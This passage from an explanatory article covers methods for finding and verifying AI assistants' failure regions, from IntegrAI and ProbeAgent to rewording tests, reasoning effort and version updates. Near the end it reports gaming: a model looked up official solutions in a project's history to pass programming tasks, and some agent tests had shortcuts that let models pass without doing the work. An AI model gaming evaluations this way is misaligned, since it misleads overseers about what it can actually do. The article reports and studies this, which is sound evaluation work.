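Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the loop with a region of photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The algorithm then found a photograph outside the region that resembled this description, showing a city street on a clear night with a lot of cars. It also found the photograph inside the region that resembled the description least, showing a highway on a clear night. With these two photographs added, the next description excluded busy city streets. After one more round, the language model described a "clear and uncongested highway" at night in various weather conditions.

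Examples from outside the region matter because a description can be true of every case inside and still be too broad. In another test, the language model had to name the object common to a set of photographs. It answered "fruit" when it saw only examples from inside the region, and "apple" when it also saw some from outside. The average benefit was small. Descriptions scored 65.1 out of 100 for similarity to the right word without outside examples, 67.0 with them and 68.0 after ten rounds of the loop, with a standard error of about 3 on each score.

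Finding the regions was the weaker half. The researchers planted known regions in three datasets by simulating a model and a person who were each good at some things and bad at others, and measured how well IntegrAI recovered them. It scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance performance and 1 is a perfect match. Three rival methods mostly did worse. On real MMLU questions, a simulated team that followed the rules from IntegrAI's ten regions was wrong 45.3 percent of the time, the same as with K-means, a much simpler standard clustering method.

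### Four methods on the same test

IntegrAI's rules failed to help people with MMLU questions in a user trial. The rules or the way they were taught could have been at fault. Stringham and colleagues tested the rules using two datasets whose teachable groups they already knew. They hid the group labels and checked whether four methods could rediscover the groups from the model's errors.

The simplest method, direct prompting, gives GPT-4o all the questions a model got wrong and asks what kinds of question they are. The prompt tells it to avoid vague words such as "complex". D5 gives GPT-4o both the questions the model got wrong and those it got right, and asks what distinguishes them. It then checks each proposed description against individual questions to see whether it applies more often to those the model got wrong. The researchers also adapted IntegrAI so that it looked only for the model's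 errors and ignored human habits.

The fourth method, mapper graphs, comes from topology, the mathematics of shape. It first divides the questions into overlapping bands by the length of their embeddings, and groups similar questions within each band. Because the bands overlap, a question can belong to two groups, and the method links groups that share questions. It then merges linked groups that contain errors as long as merging raises the product of coverage and error ratio. This product is 0.16 for the first region in the worked cases above and about 0.04 for the second, so the method would rank the worse model's region well ahead. Finally, GPT-4o describes each merged group.

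Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For each known pattern, only the best-matching description counted. On a set of direct-prompting results, its scores differed from a human judge's by only 0.05 on average. The researchers read some of the descriptions and found that those scored 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, those scored 3 often lacked something important and could mislead, and those scored 2 were useless.

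| Model and dataset | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | no result |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school mathematics | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school mathematics | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
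| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting scored close to 4 in several settings and above 4 in one. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when the researchers supplied the model's written reasoning for each wrong answer. For a group of problems on multiplying and dividing fractions, direct prompting produced "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division", which scored 4. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI produced a sentence about complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which scored 3. That sentence would tell a student very little, and people who learned rules like it had little chance of using them well.

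Direct prompting, the crudest method, did best, which is odd because it uses only wrong answers and so can't test whether a feature of the errors is also common among the successes. D5 was designed to fix that problem but scored lower in six of the seven settings. Stringham and colleagues have no explanation. Adding the model's written reasoning helped in some settings and hurt in others, partly because some descriptions then focused more on the number of steps in a problem and less on its subject.

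The scores also overstate how well all four methods work, since they measure only whether a method found the known patterns. A method that found five real patterns and invented five more would score no lower for the invented ones, though a user who learned all ten would avoid the model in five areas where it works well. The high scores in MMLU mathematics are also less impressive than they look, because every subject there was a failure pattern and a method could hardly name a wrong one.

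### Newer ways to find weaknesses

A flat list of groups forces a choice between broad and narrow warnings. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that choice by arranging a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a tree. The method needs the questions and the tested model's result on each one. A language model first describes the ability that each question requires. The program embeds these descriptions and repeatedly splits them into clusters, from the whole benchmark down to single questions. A language model then names each branch, working upwards from the smallest.

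The program searches the tree for weaknesses from the top down. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chose. The branch becomes a warning only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the threshold. If a model is weak in algebra overall and in abstract algebra, but good at basic arithmetic operations, the program keeps going down instead of issuing a warning for all of algebra. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1 percent of the time when counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1 percent of the time when analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. These correspond to error ratios, as used above, of 0.33 and 1.04.

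In a test with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree recovered them better than two older methods, one of them closely related to D5, and was cheaper. But it runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some branches will be flagged as weak by chance.

EvalTree can only find weaknesses that the benchmark happens to test. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, have a language model write new questions instead. Their program starts with seed questions, from a benchmark or from the user, and needs questions whose answers it can verify by running code or searching the web. At each step it either moves to a new topic or writes variations on a question it already has. To decide which earlier question *v* to build on, it picks the one with the highest value of

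*p*(*v*) + *β* √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of new questions written from *v* that the model got wrong, *N*(*v*) is the number of times the program has built on *v*, and *N*(*u*) is the same count for the question that *v* came from. The first part favours places where the model keeps failing, and the second favours places the program has hardly explored. *β* sets the balance between them.

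ProbeLLM then clusters the failures by both the question and the kind of mistake. To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures, plus some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. This pairing uses the same idea as IntegrAI's counterexamples. For DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the 12 models tested, the search produced ten clusters with about 11 failures each, while the existing benchmarks had produced four clusters with about 30 each.

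Because the search targets failures, its output can't be used to calculate coverage or error ratio. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36 percent of the generated questions wrong when the seeds came from MMLU, but that figure depends on how heavily the program focused on weak spots. Deciding whether a cluster needs a warning still requires measuring how often users ask such questions and how often the answers are wrong.

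In newer generations of GPT and Mistral models, the failures formed fewer and tighter clusters in specialised fields. One cluster was about hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. Even an accurate warning about that topic may be useless to almost all users.

### Failures of current agents

The most recent work is on agents, assistants that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files or running programs. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, in 22 combinations of model and surrounding software. Each test needs a working computer environment with a task, a reference solution and a program that checks the result, which is much more than a question and an answer.

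The search found 1,244 failures and sorted them into 565 groups, or about two failures per group. The largest group had 15 members. Claude Opus 5 had 55 failures, none in a group with more than four members, so a single warning would have covered at most 7 percent of the failures found for that model. The descriptions are specific, such as that an agent stays in research until the run ends and never creates the file it was supposed to deliver, but nobody could learn hundreds of them.

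Part of this fragmentation comes from the method, which keeps looking for new kinds of task and sorts failures finely. In one comparison, the same 961 failures formed 505 groups with a rule that keeps each group tight and 23 groups without it. One of those 23 contained 650 failures. Descriptions of the broader groups were also less accurate, matching new failures 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for the tight groups. The number of failure patterns counted for a model therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher chooses to group its failures.

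Sorting failures into broader groups makes them easier to teach. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts at scientific research tasks by eight combinations of model and software, and organised the failures into 45 patterns. The same patterns recurred in all eight combinations, including those with the strongest models. By contrast, only 27 of the 565 groups in ProbeAgent contained failures from more than one combination. A developer fixing a bug will prefer the narrow groups, but a user who switches between assistants would get more from the broad ones, if they are accurate enough.

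A plausible description of a failure can also be wrong. ProbeAgent tests its explanations by building new tasks that keep the supposed cause and change the rest. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested this way, the same kind of failure never recurred. Only 20 explanations were tested on at least three new tasks and had the failure recur in at least two-thirds of them. For most of the others, the failure recurred too rarely or there were too few tests. None of the methods in the Stringham comparison includes a step like this, so some of their descriptions may reflect chance failures in one batch of questions.

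Sometimes the test is at fault. Of 1,451 draft tasks for ProbeAgent, an automatic check rejected 349, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed the check. The most common defect was a shortcut that let a model pass without doing the intended work. Zeng and colleagues found a related problem in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. In their tree, GPT-4 appeared weaker than some much smaller models at sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters had preferred the models that complied over the ones that refused. Anyone who turns a low-scoring group into a warning should first read some of the answers.

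Language models now do most of this reading, even of their own failures. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether agents can work out the laws of simulated worlds. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise and classify all the failures of the two strongest agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 itself. A model that misunderstands a problem when solving it may misunderstand it again when explaining the failure, although in this case Claude Opus 4.7 could see the right answer.

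### Sorting by cause

Some tools sort errors by the type of mistake, regardless of the question's topic. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 of the wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets. Their method needs the questions and the models' answers, and uses reference answers and other models' correct answers where these exist. A language model labels the first major mistake in each wrong answer, then merges the labels into categories. There are 17 categories, and the most common are faulty logic and leaving out something the question required.

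These categories are not failure regions, because a doctor can tell before asking that a question is about fractions or virology, but not that the answer will leave something out. The warning "It often omits required details" doesn't help the doctor decide whether to use the assistant, but it does help them check the answer, for example by comparing it with the request point by point.

Researchers also still build such lists by hand. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews published studies and divides the failures into fundamental ones that affect many tasks, limitations in particular fields, and cases where a small change to the prompt changes the result. One of its examples is that models can give different answers when the same information comes in a different order. A survey like this needs no access to any model, but its evidence comes from many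 models of different ages, so it works best as a list of suspected failures to test on the assistant at hand.

### From the dataset to the user's own questions

These methods all map a set of questions that somebody has collected or generated, but users ask their own. Stringham and colleagues note that no method can find a failure if the dataset contains no examples of it.

Even a correctly identified region can matter much more or less to a particular user than the dataset suggests. In the first worked case, the region made up 9 percent of the questions and covered 20 percent of the errors. Suppose the model's error rates inside and outside the region stay the same. In a hospital where only 1 percent of questions fall inside the region, coverage drops to about 2.5 percent, and the warning is hardly worth giving. In a department where 40 percent do, coverage rises to about 63 percent. The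 error ratio doesn't depend on how many questions fall inside the region, but it will change if the staff's questions are harder or messier than the ones in the dataset.

Some weaknesses carry over to similar datasets. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from competition mathematics problems and used it to sort a separate set of college mathematics questions. Models generally did badly on the college questions that fell into the weak branches. But both sets consist of clearly stated mathematics problems with known answers, so the test is weak evidence that such a tree could predict failures on messier questions, such as a nurse's incomplete question about a dose.

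Zeng and colleagues also applied their method to WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to what users need. These requests have no answer key, so the researchers measured how often one small model's reply was preferred to another's. A weakness on this measure means that the model does worse than the other model, but both replies could still be right or both wrong.

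When no dataset covers a task, one could try to predict the failures. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks, without the questions or results, and asked it to predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored. On a scale of 0 to 100, its predictions were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 for always guessing the mean. Seven doctoral students who tried 20 descriptions each were off by 19.6 points. GPT-5 was more useful for predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder. That could help a hospital decide which tasks to test first, but an average error of 15 points is too large to warn users whether an assistant fails 5 or 20 percent of the time.

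Another approach is to have a model match the user's question to the known failure regions. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) developed a way for a language model to write short summaries of how another model behaves on a given skill or topic, and evaluated whether the summaries were accurate, clear and able to distinguish one model from another. In *RPRA* (2026), a model reads this kind of report card together with a new question, looks for similar questions in the card, and predicts what grade the answer would get. The user doesn't have to do the matching, but the quality of the prediction is limited by the record behind the card.

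The most direct remedy is to build the dataset from users' own questions. A hospital could take a random sample of real requests, have experts grade the answers, and give the wrong ones to a language model with the direct prompt, which is the cheapest method and did best in the Stringham tests. It should also keep the right answers, which it needs to calculate an error ratio. If the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, 300 graded requests will contain about 15 errors, which is enough to reveal one large failure region but probably not a second.

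## Test whether a failure region survives rewording and repetition

Suppose eight of the 15 errors in the hospital's sample involve converting drug doses between units. This pattern suggests a failure region, but each error is a single answer to one person's wording, on one setting of the assistant. Before warning its staff, the hospital should find out how much of the pattern remains when it repeats the questions, rewords them and changes the setting.

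The same model can give different answers for three reasons. Users may word the same question differently, as when a nurse types "mcg to mg?" and a doctor writes a full sentence. The assistant also picks each word partly by chance, which is called random sampling. Finally, its settings can differ, especially reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

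### Rewording changes single answers more than averages

Early results suggested that wording strongly affected models' performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises two of them, both from 2024. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many different wordings, and found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

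Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring was to blame. One common scoring method searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed format. Another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without having it write a reply. Both can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in different words.

The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. With the older scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates (on a scale from 0 to 1). The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent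 expressions gave similarly stable scores, so the remedy is careful scoring, whether or not a language model does it.

Hua and colleagues concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. This is convincing for average scores, but their data show less stability for single questions. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions, and for only 52 percent of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause these differences. More than a quarter of the questions would therefore appear on a list of failures under some templates but not others.

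Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. For one small Qwen model, the original result differed from the most common result across the rewordings on 23 percent of the questions, yet accuracy was the same whichever result was used.

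That 23 percent depends partly on what the researchers counted, which on factual questions included switches from a wrong answer to no answer. Such switches matter much less on school mathematics problems, where GPT-4.1 had mixed results across the rewordings for 15 percent of problems. Some of the rewordings, which a language model wrote, may also have been faulty. When people checked about 1,250 of them, they agreed in 92 to 98 percent of cases that the question was still exactly the same. Because each problem had several rewordings, a few bad ones could explain much of the 15 percent.

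Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same combination in 34 models: the models gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 percent of questions across five rewordings, but their ranking hardly changed. They scored each model by its most probable next word, a method close to the one Hua and colleagues criticised. Most models also did slightly worse on the reworded questions than on the originals, perhaps because they had seen the originals in training. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, raises the same possibility for two small models that lost 6 to 10 points. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing with its own unpublished questions.

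Newer models answer more consistently when the prompt changes. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports how consistently models answered four wordings of the same request about medical images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 0.95, compared with 0.67 for MedGemma, a smaller medical model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three different sets of instructions, and its accuracy stayed between 98.6 and 98.8 percent. However, Ku didn't reword the questions, and a model that is almost always right has few wrong answers that different instructions could change.

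No single wording works best everywhere. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, 54 percent of the variation in results on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. Advice to phrase requests a certain way will therefore help with some questions and hurt with others.

### How often the same question fails again

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of chance in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80 percent of the problems. On the rest, its result varied between runs.

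Chance plays a larger part in the failures than in the results as a whole, especially for a strong model. GPT-5 got 28 of Ku's law school questions wrong in its first run, but its most common answer over five runs was right for 18 of them, so almost two-thirds of a failure list from that first run would have been questions it usually gets right. These results don't support Ku's conclusion that GPT-5's errors repeat every time, even though it gave the same answer in all five runs to 93 percent of the questions.

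It may seem that the answer is to repeat every question many times, but new questions are usually worth more. If a test has *N* questions and asks each one *R* times, the variance of the average score is

(*σ*² + *μ*/*R*) / *N*

Here *σ*² measures how much the chance of success differs from one question to another. The term *μ* measures how much the result varies when the model tries the same question again, and is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success on one question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same division. Repeating questions reduces only the error from *μ*, while adding questions reduces the error from both. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, *μ* was about a third of *σ*², so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 percent. They recommend running each question two or three times,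 which is enough to measure the randomness, and spending the rest of the budget on more questions.

Their figures come from one set of programming problems with the randomness set fairly low. Models also differ a lot in how much their scores vary between runs. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a counting test, the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3.

### Humanity's First Exam

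Most studies test rewording and repetition separately. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google researchers published in November, combines the two, using current models and tasks that most people find easy.

The benchmark consists of prompt families, sets of closely related prompts that test the same ability with different wording or details. In one family, the first prompt shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. The others ask for the third letters on a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonants on a whiteboard. The prompts differ in more than wording, because the picture and the right answer can change too.

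To build the families, the researchers started from simple mistakes that people had posted on social media, sorted them into 23 skills and wrote new starting prompts for each skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and if reviewers judged it simple, relatable and surprising for a model to fail. They then wrote four variants of each prompt and kept only those that made some model fail. This produced 315 families.

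Four people attempted each starting prompt without calculators or other tools, and the researchers dropped the prompt's family if fewer than three succeeded. They removed another 115 families after an audit, mostly for ambiguous prompts or wrong reference answers. They then dropped one variant per family, either one the audit had flagged or the easiest. That left 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 316 of the prompts include an image.

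Each of 18 models then tried every prompt six times. The ordinary measure is the share of single tries that were right. The stricter one estimates how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it had four tries at each prompt in a family. If *c* of the six answers to a prompt were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. This chance is 1 if all six answers were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four prompts, so a single slip in 24 tries cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

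The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but averaged 86 percent on the all-16 measure. Some drop is inevitable, but this one was smaller than it would have been if the tries were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its tries were independent, it would get all 16 right about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it scored 92.4 percent.

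Its failures must therefore be concentrated on single prompts or on whole families, and the published scores can be used to distinguish the two. The third column of this table assumes that every try is independent. The fourth allows a prompt to fail repeatedly, but assumes that this is unrelated to whether the other prompts in its family fail.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if tries were independent | All 16 right, if prompts were independent | All 16 right, measured |
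|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (older) | 77.3% | 2% | 18% | 31.7% |
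| Claude Sonnet 5 (older) | 66.6% | under 1% | 11% | 32.9% |

Where the current models' failures cluster, they nearly always cluster on single prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's few failures were mostly on prompts that it got wrong nearly every time, so most of them would recur if the prompts were repeated.

### Failures rarely spread to related prompts

Models that failed one prompt in a family usually got the others right. If the family marked an ability that the model lacked, the model would tend to fail the others too. Kelly and colleagues measured the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if failing one prompt has no bearing on the others and 1 if the model always passes or fails all four together. For the top 12 models, it was between 0.09 and 0.20. Depending on the model, in 61 to 85 percent of families with any failure, the model failed only one prompt and got the other three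 right on all six tries.

This makes it risky to turn a single failure into a rule. If a user sees Gemini 4 Carbon fail on the neon sign prompt and concludes that it can't tell the colours of letters, that rule will usually be wrong about the other three prompts in the family. The user would double-check correct answers and might stop believing the warning.

The two older models in the table show much more clustering. Claude Sonnet 5 got all 16 tries right in about three times as many families as it would have if its prompts had failed independently. Refusals may explain part of that gap, since some Claude models declined to answer certain families, but Gemini 3 Flash shows a clear gap too. The older models seem to have lacked more abilities entirely, while current models fail in scattered cases. This fits the hundreds of tiny failure groups that ProbeAgent found in current agents.

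Much broader categories do hold up. One language model attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second model attributed 72 percent. Since 58 percent of the prompts included an image, a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without.

But the warning "check anything that involves an image" is weaker than the 73 percent makes it seem. The two weakest models produced about a third of all the wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on vision (90.2 percent on the all-16 measure) as on reasoning and language (88.9 percent). Across all 18 models, average accuracy on the starting prompts in the vision category was 83 percent. That is an error ratio of about 0.2, well below the 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues required.

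Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed tries. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three prompts had 11 wrong answers in total.

A flaw in the prompt could cause this, although that family had passed the audit. The errors may also depend on a detail that varies within a family. In 16 percent of the failures, for example, the model made a mistake about an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another. "Objects that overlap" may be a better failure pattern than "counting objects", and it would include prompts from many families. To find patterns like this, researchers have to compare a failed prompt with the most similar prompts that the model answered correctly,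 as IntegrAI and ProbeLLM do when they describe a region.

### People and models find different things hard

Kelly and colleagues also compared the models' results with those of the people who had tried the starting prompts. The people did worst on mathematics and rule-following, with 76 percent right, and best on vision, with 84 percent. The models did best on mathematics, with 98 percent right, and worst on vision, with 83 percent. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, though people found them easy.

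A user who assumes that the model does badly on the same things as people is therefore worse off than one who guesses at random, at least on tasks like these. The people's results don't help predict the models' failures on single prompts either. The models did slightly worse on starting prompts that all four people had solved (89 percent) than on those that three had solved (93 percent).

Every prompt had to make at least one model fail, which may exaggerate the reversal. If models rarely fail simple logic puzzles, the puzzles that qualified were probably harder than usual for people too, whereas in vision a plain picture could qualify. The people's scores also come from all 315 candidate prompts and the models' from the 136 that remained, so only the order of the categories can be compared between people and models.

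Without the same selection, the models would make fewer errors, as they would on everyday requests, and their failures might cluster more. A prompt could qualify because of one unlucky answer in 20 or more tries, and such failures don't repeat in related prompts. Requiring every prompt to pass the same test also made the families more alike in difficulty, which lowers the correlation within them.

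However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't target those models' mistakes. The results are good evidence against basing a rule on one failed prompt, but weaker evidence that current models have no failure regions in ordinary use.

### Low reasoning effort changes the map

All the results above come from each model's highest tested effort. Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at low effort, where some had different weaknesses. The table gives scores on the all-16 measure.

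| Model and effort | Mathematics and rule-following | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 57.2% | 88.9% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 55.1% | 63.1% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
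| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 95.8% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 81.8% |

Mathematics and rule-following went from the best category at high effort to the worst at low effort for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. If a hospital tested Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and warned its staff about images, staff who used it at low effort would be unprepared for mistakes in arithmetic or in sorting a list. Gemini 4 Neon barely changed, perhaps because "low" means something different for each model. At low effort, Neon still used an average of 787 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon used 29.

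Higher effort can also make results worse. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5 to 74.0 percent but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. Even the Sol model's accuracy fell from 70 to 50 percent on one type of apparatus, while rising from 40 to 100 percent on another. Each type had only ten test cases.

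Small reversals like the second one may be due to chance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave agents 89 command-line tasks and ran each task once per setting. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. In a separate experiment with four runs per setting, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. A tester who runs each task only once therefore can't tell whether the setting or luck made the difference.

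Effort can also change how a model gets its answers. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. After researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent. Anyone comparing settings should first make sure that the model can't look up the answers.

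### A test to run before publishing a warning

None of these studies sets a threshold for publishing a warning, so any numbers are a matter of judgement. For the suspected weakness in dose conversion, the hospital could run a test of moderate size:

1. Before collecting new answers, write down the failure pattern, the model version, the effort setting and the error ratio that would justify a warning.
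2. Ask a colleague who has read the description, but not the original errors, to write 40 new questions that fit it and 40 similar ones that don't. Keep all of them, including those that turn out to be easy for the model.
3. Write each question in three ways, one of them as short and hurried as a real message. Have a second person confirm that the right answer is still the same.
4. Ask each version twice, in separate conversations, at the setting that staff normally use. This gives 240 answers inside the suspected region and 240 outside it.
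5. At every other effort setting that staff can choose, ask the first version of each question twice. This adds 160 answers per setting.
6. Grade the answers by meaning, not format, and count refusals separately. A language model can do the first round of grading against written reference answers if an expert checks a sample.

The plan uses many questions and few repeats, for the reason Zhou and colleagues give. The margin of error should also depend on the number of questions, because six answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If a third of the answers inside the region are wrong, the margin with 40 questions could be as large as 15 percentage points either way. Treating all 240 answers as independent would give a misleadingly small margin of 6 points.

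The hospital should not publish the warning if the error ratio inside the region is below the minimum it chose, if the error rate there isn't clearly higher than outside, or if the errors come from only a few questions, say fewer than ten of the 40. In the last case, the model does fail on something, but the description hasn't captured it. Staff can compare those questions with similar ones the model got right, write a narrower description, and test it on new questions.

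If the errors mostly disappear with one of the three wordings, it may be better to teach staff that wording, once a test on new questions confirms that it helps. If they disappear at another effort setting, the hospital can tell staff to use that setting for dose conversions. A warning that applies to only one setting should name that setting, and is useful only if staff can see which one they are using.

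## Keep the guidance current when the model changes

A warning that passes this test is true of one model at one setting, and the developer may replace that model within weeks. The new model may no longer make the mistakes that the warning describes. It may also make new mistakes that no warning covers, on tasks that staff had learned to trust the old model with.

### How a more accurate system can do more harm

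*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* uses the readmission classifier to illustrate the danger of new mistakes. For a year, a doctor uses a version that is 95 percent accurate and learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but errs on elderly patients.

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 300 of them elderly. She accepts the classifier's advice on the elderly patients and decides the other cases herself. The old version is wrong about 50 patients, all of them younger, so none of its errors affects her decisions. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, but they are all elderly, so she acts on all 20 errors.

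The researchers measure an update by its compatibility score:

*C* = (inputs that both versions get right) / (inputs that the old version gets right)

The old version was right about 950 patients, and the new one is right about 930 of those, so *C* is 0.98. A score of 1 would mean no new errors. A version with only 20 errors could not have scored below 0.98, so the high score is little reassurance. Counting only the elderly patients, for whom the doctor relied on the old version, gives 280/300, or 0.93. The paper calls an update "locally compatible" with a user if it adds no errors where that user rightly trusted the old version. Whoever maintains the guidance therefore needs to know which tasks staff trust the model with, as well as where it fails.

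To test updates in the Marvin game, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn when Marvin fails.

Users may not look for new errors after an update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that they may defer to a version simply because it is the latest. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and Pareek and colleagues found that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

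### New errors in updated language models

Researchers call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such flips in updates to small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In a word problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen3 seems to have counted the classes for only one weekday instead of five.

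On one set of programming problems, after each of the five main updates, the new version got wrong at least 8 percent of the functions that the old version had written correctly. The models tested are far smaller than current assistants and answered without a reasoning phase, so the rate for a current assistant could be quite different.

Average accuracy hides these losses, as it does with rewording. A model that goes from 90 to 92 right answers out of 100 may have gained two and lost none, or gained seven and lost five. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that more answers went from right to wrong in updates that raised accuracy less, so a maintainer should test even updates that look minor.

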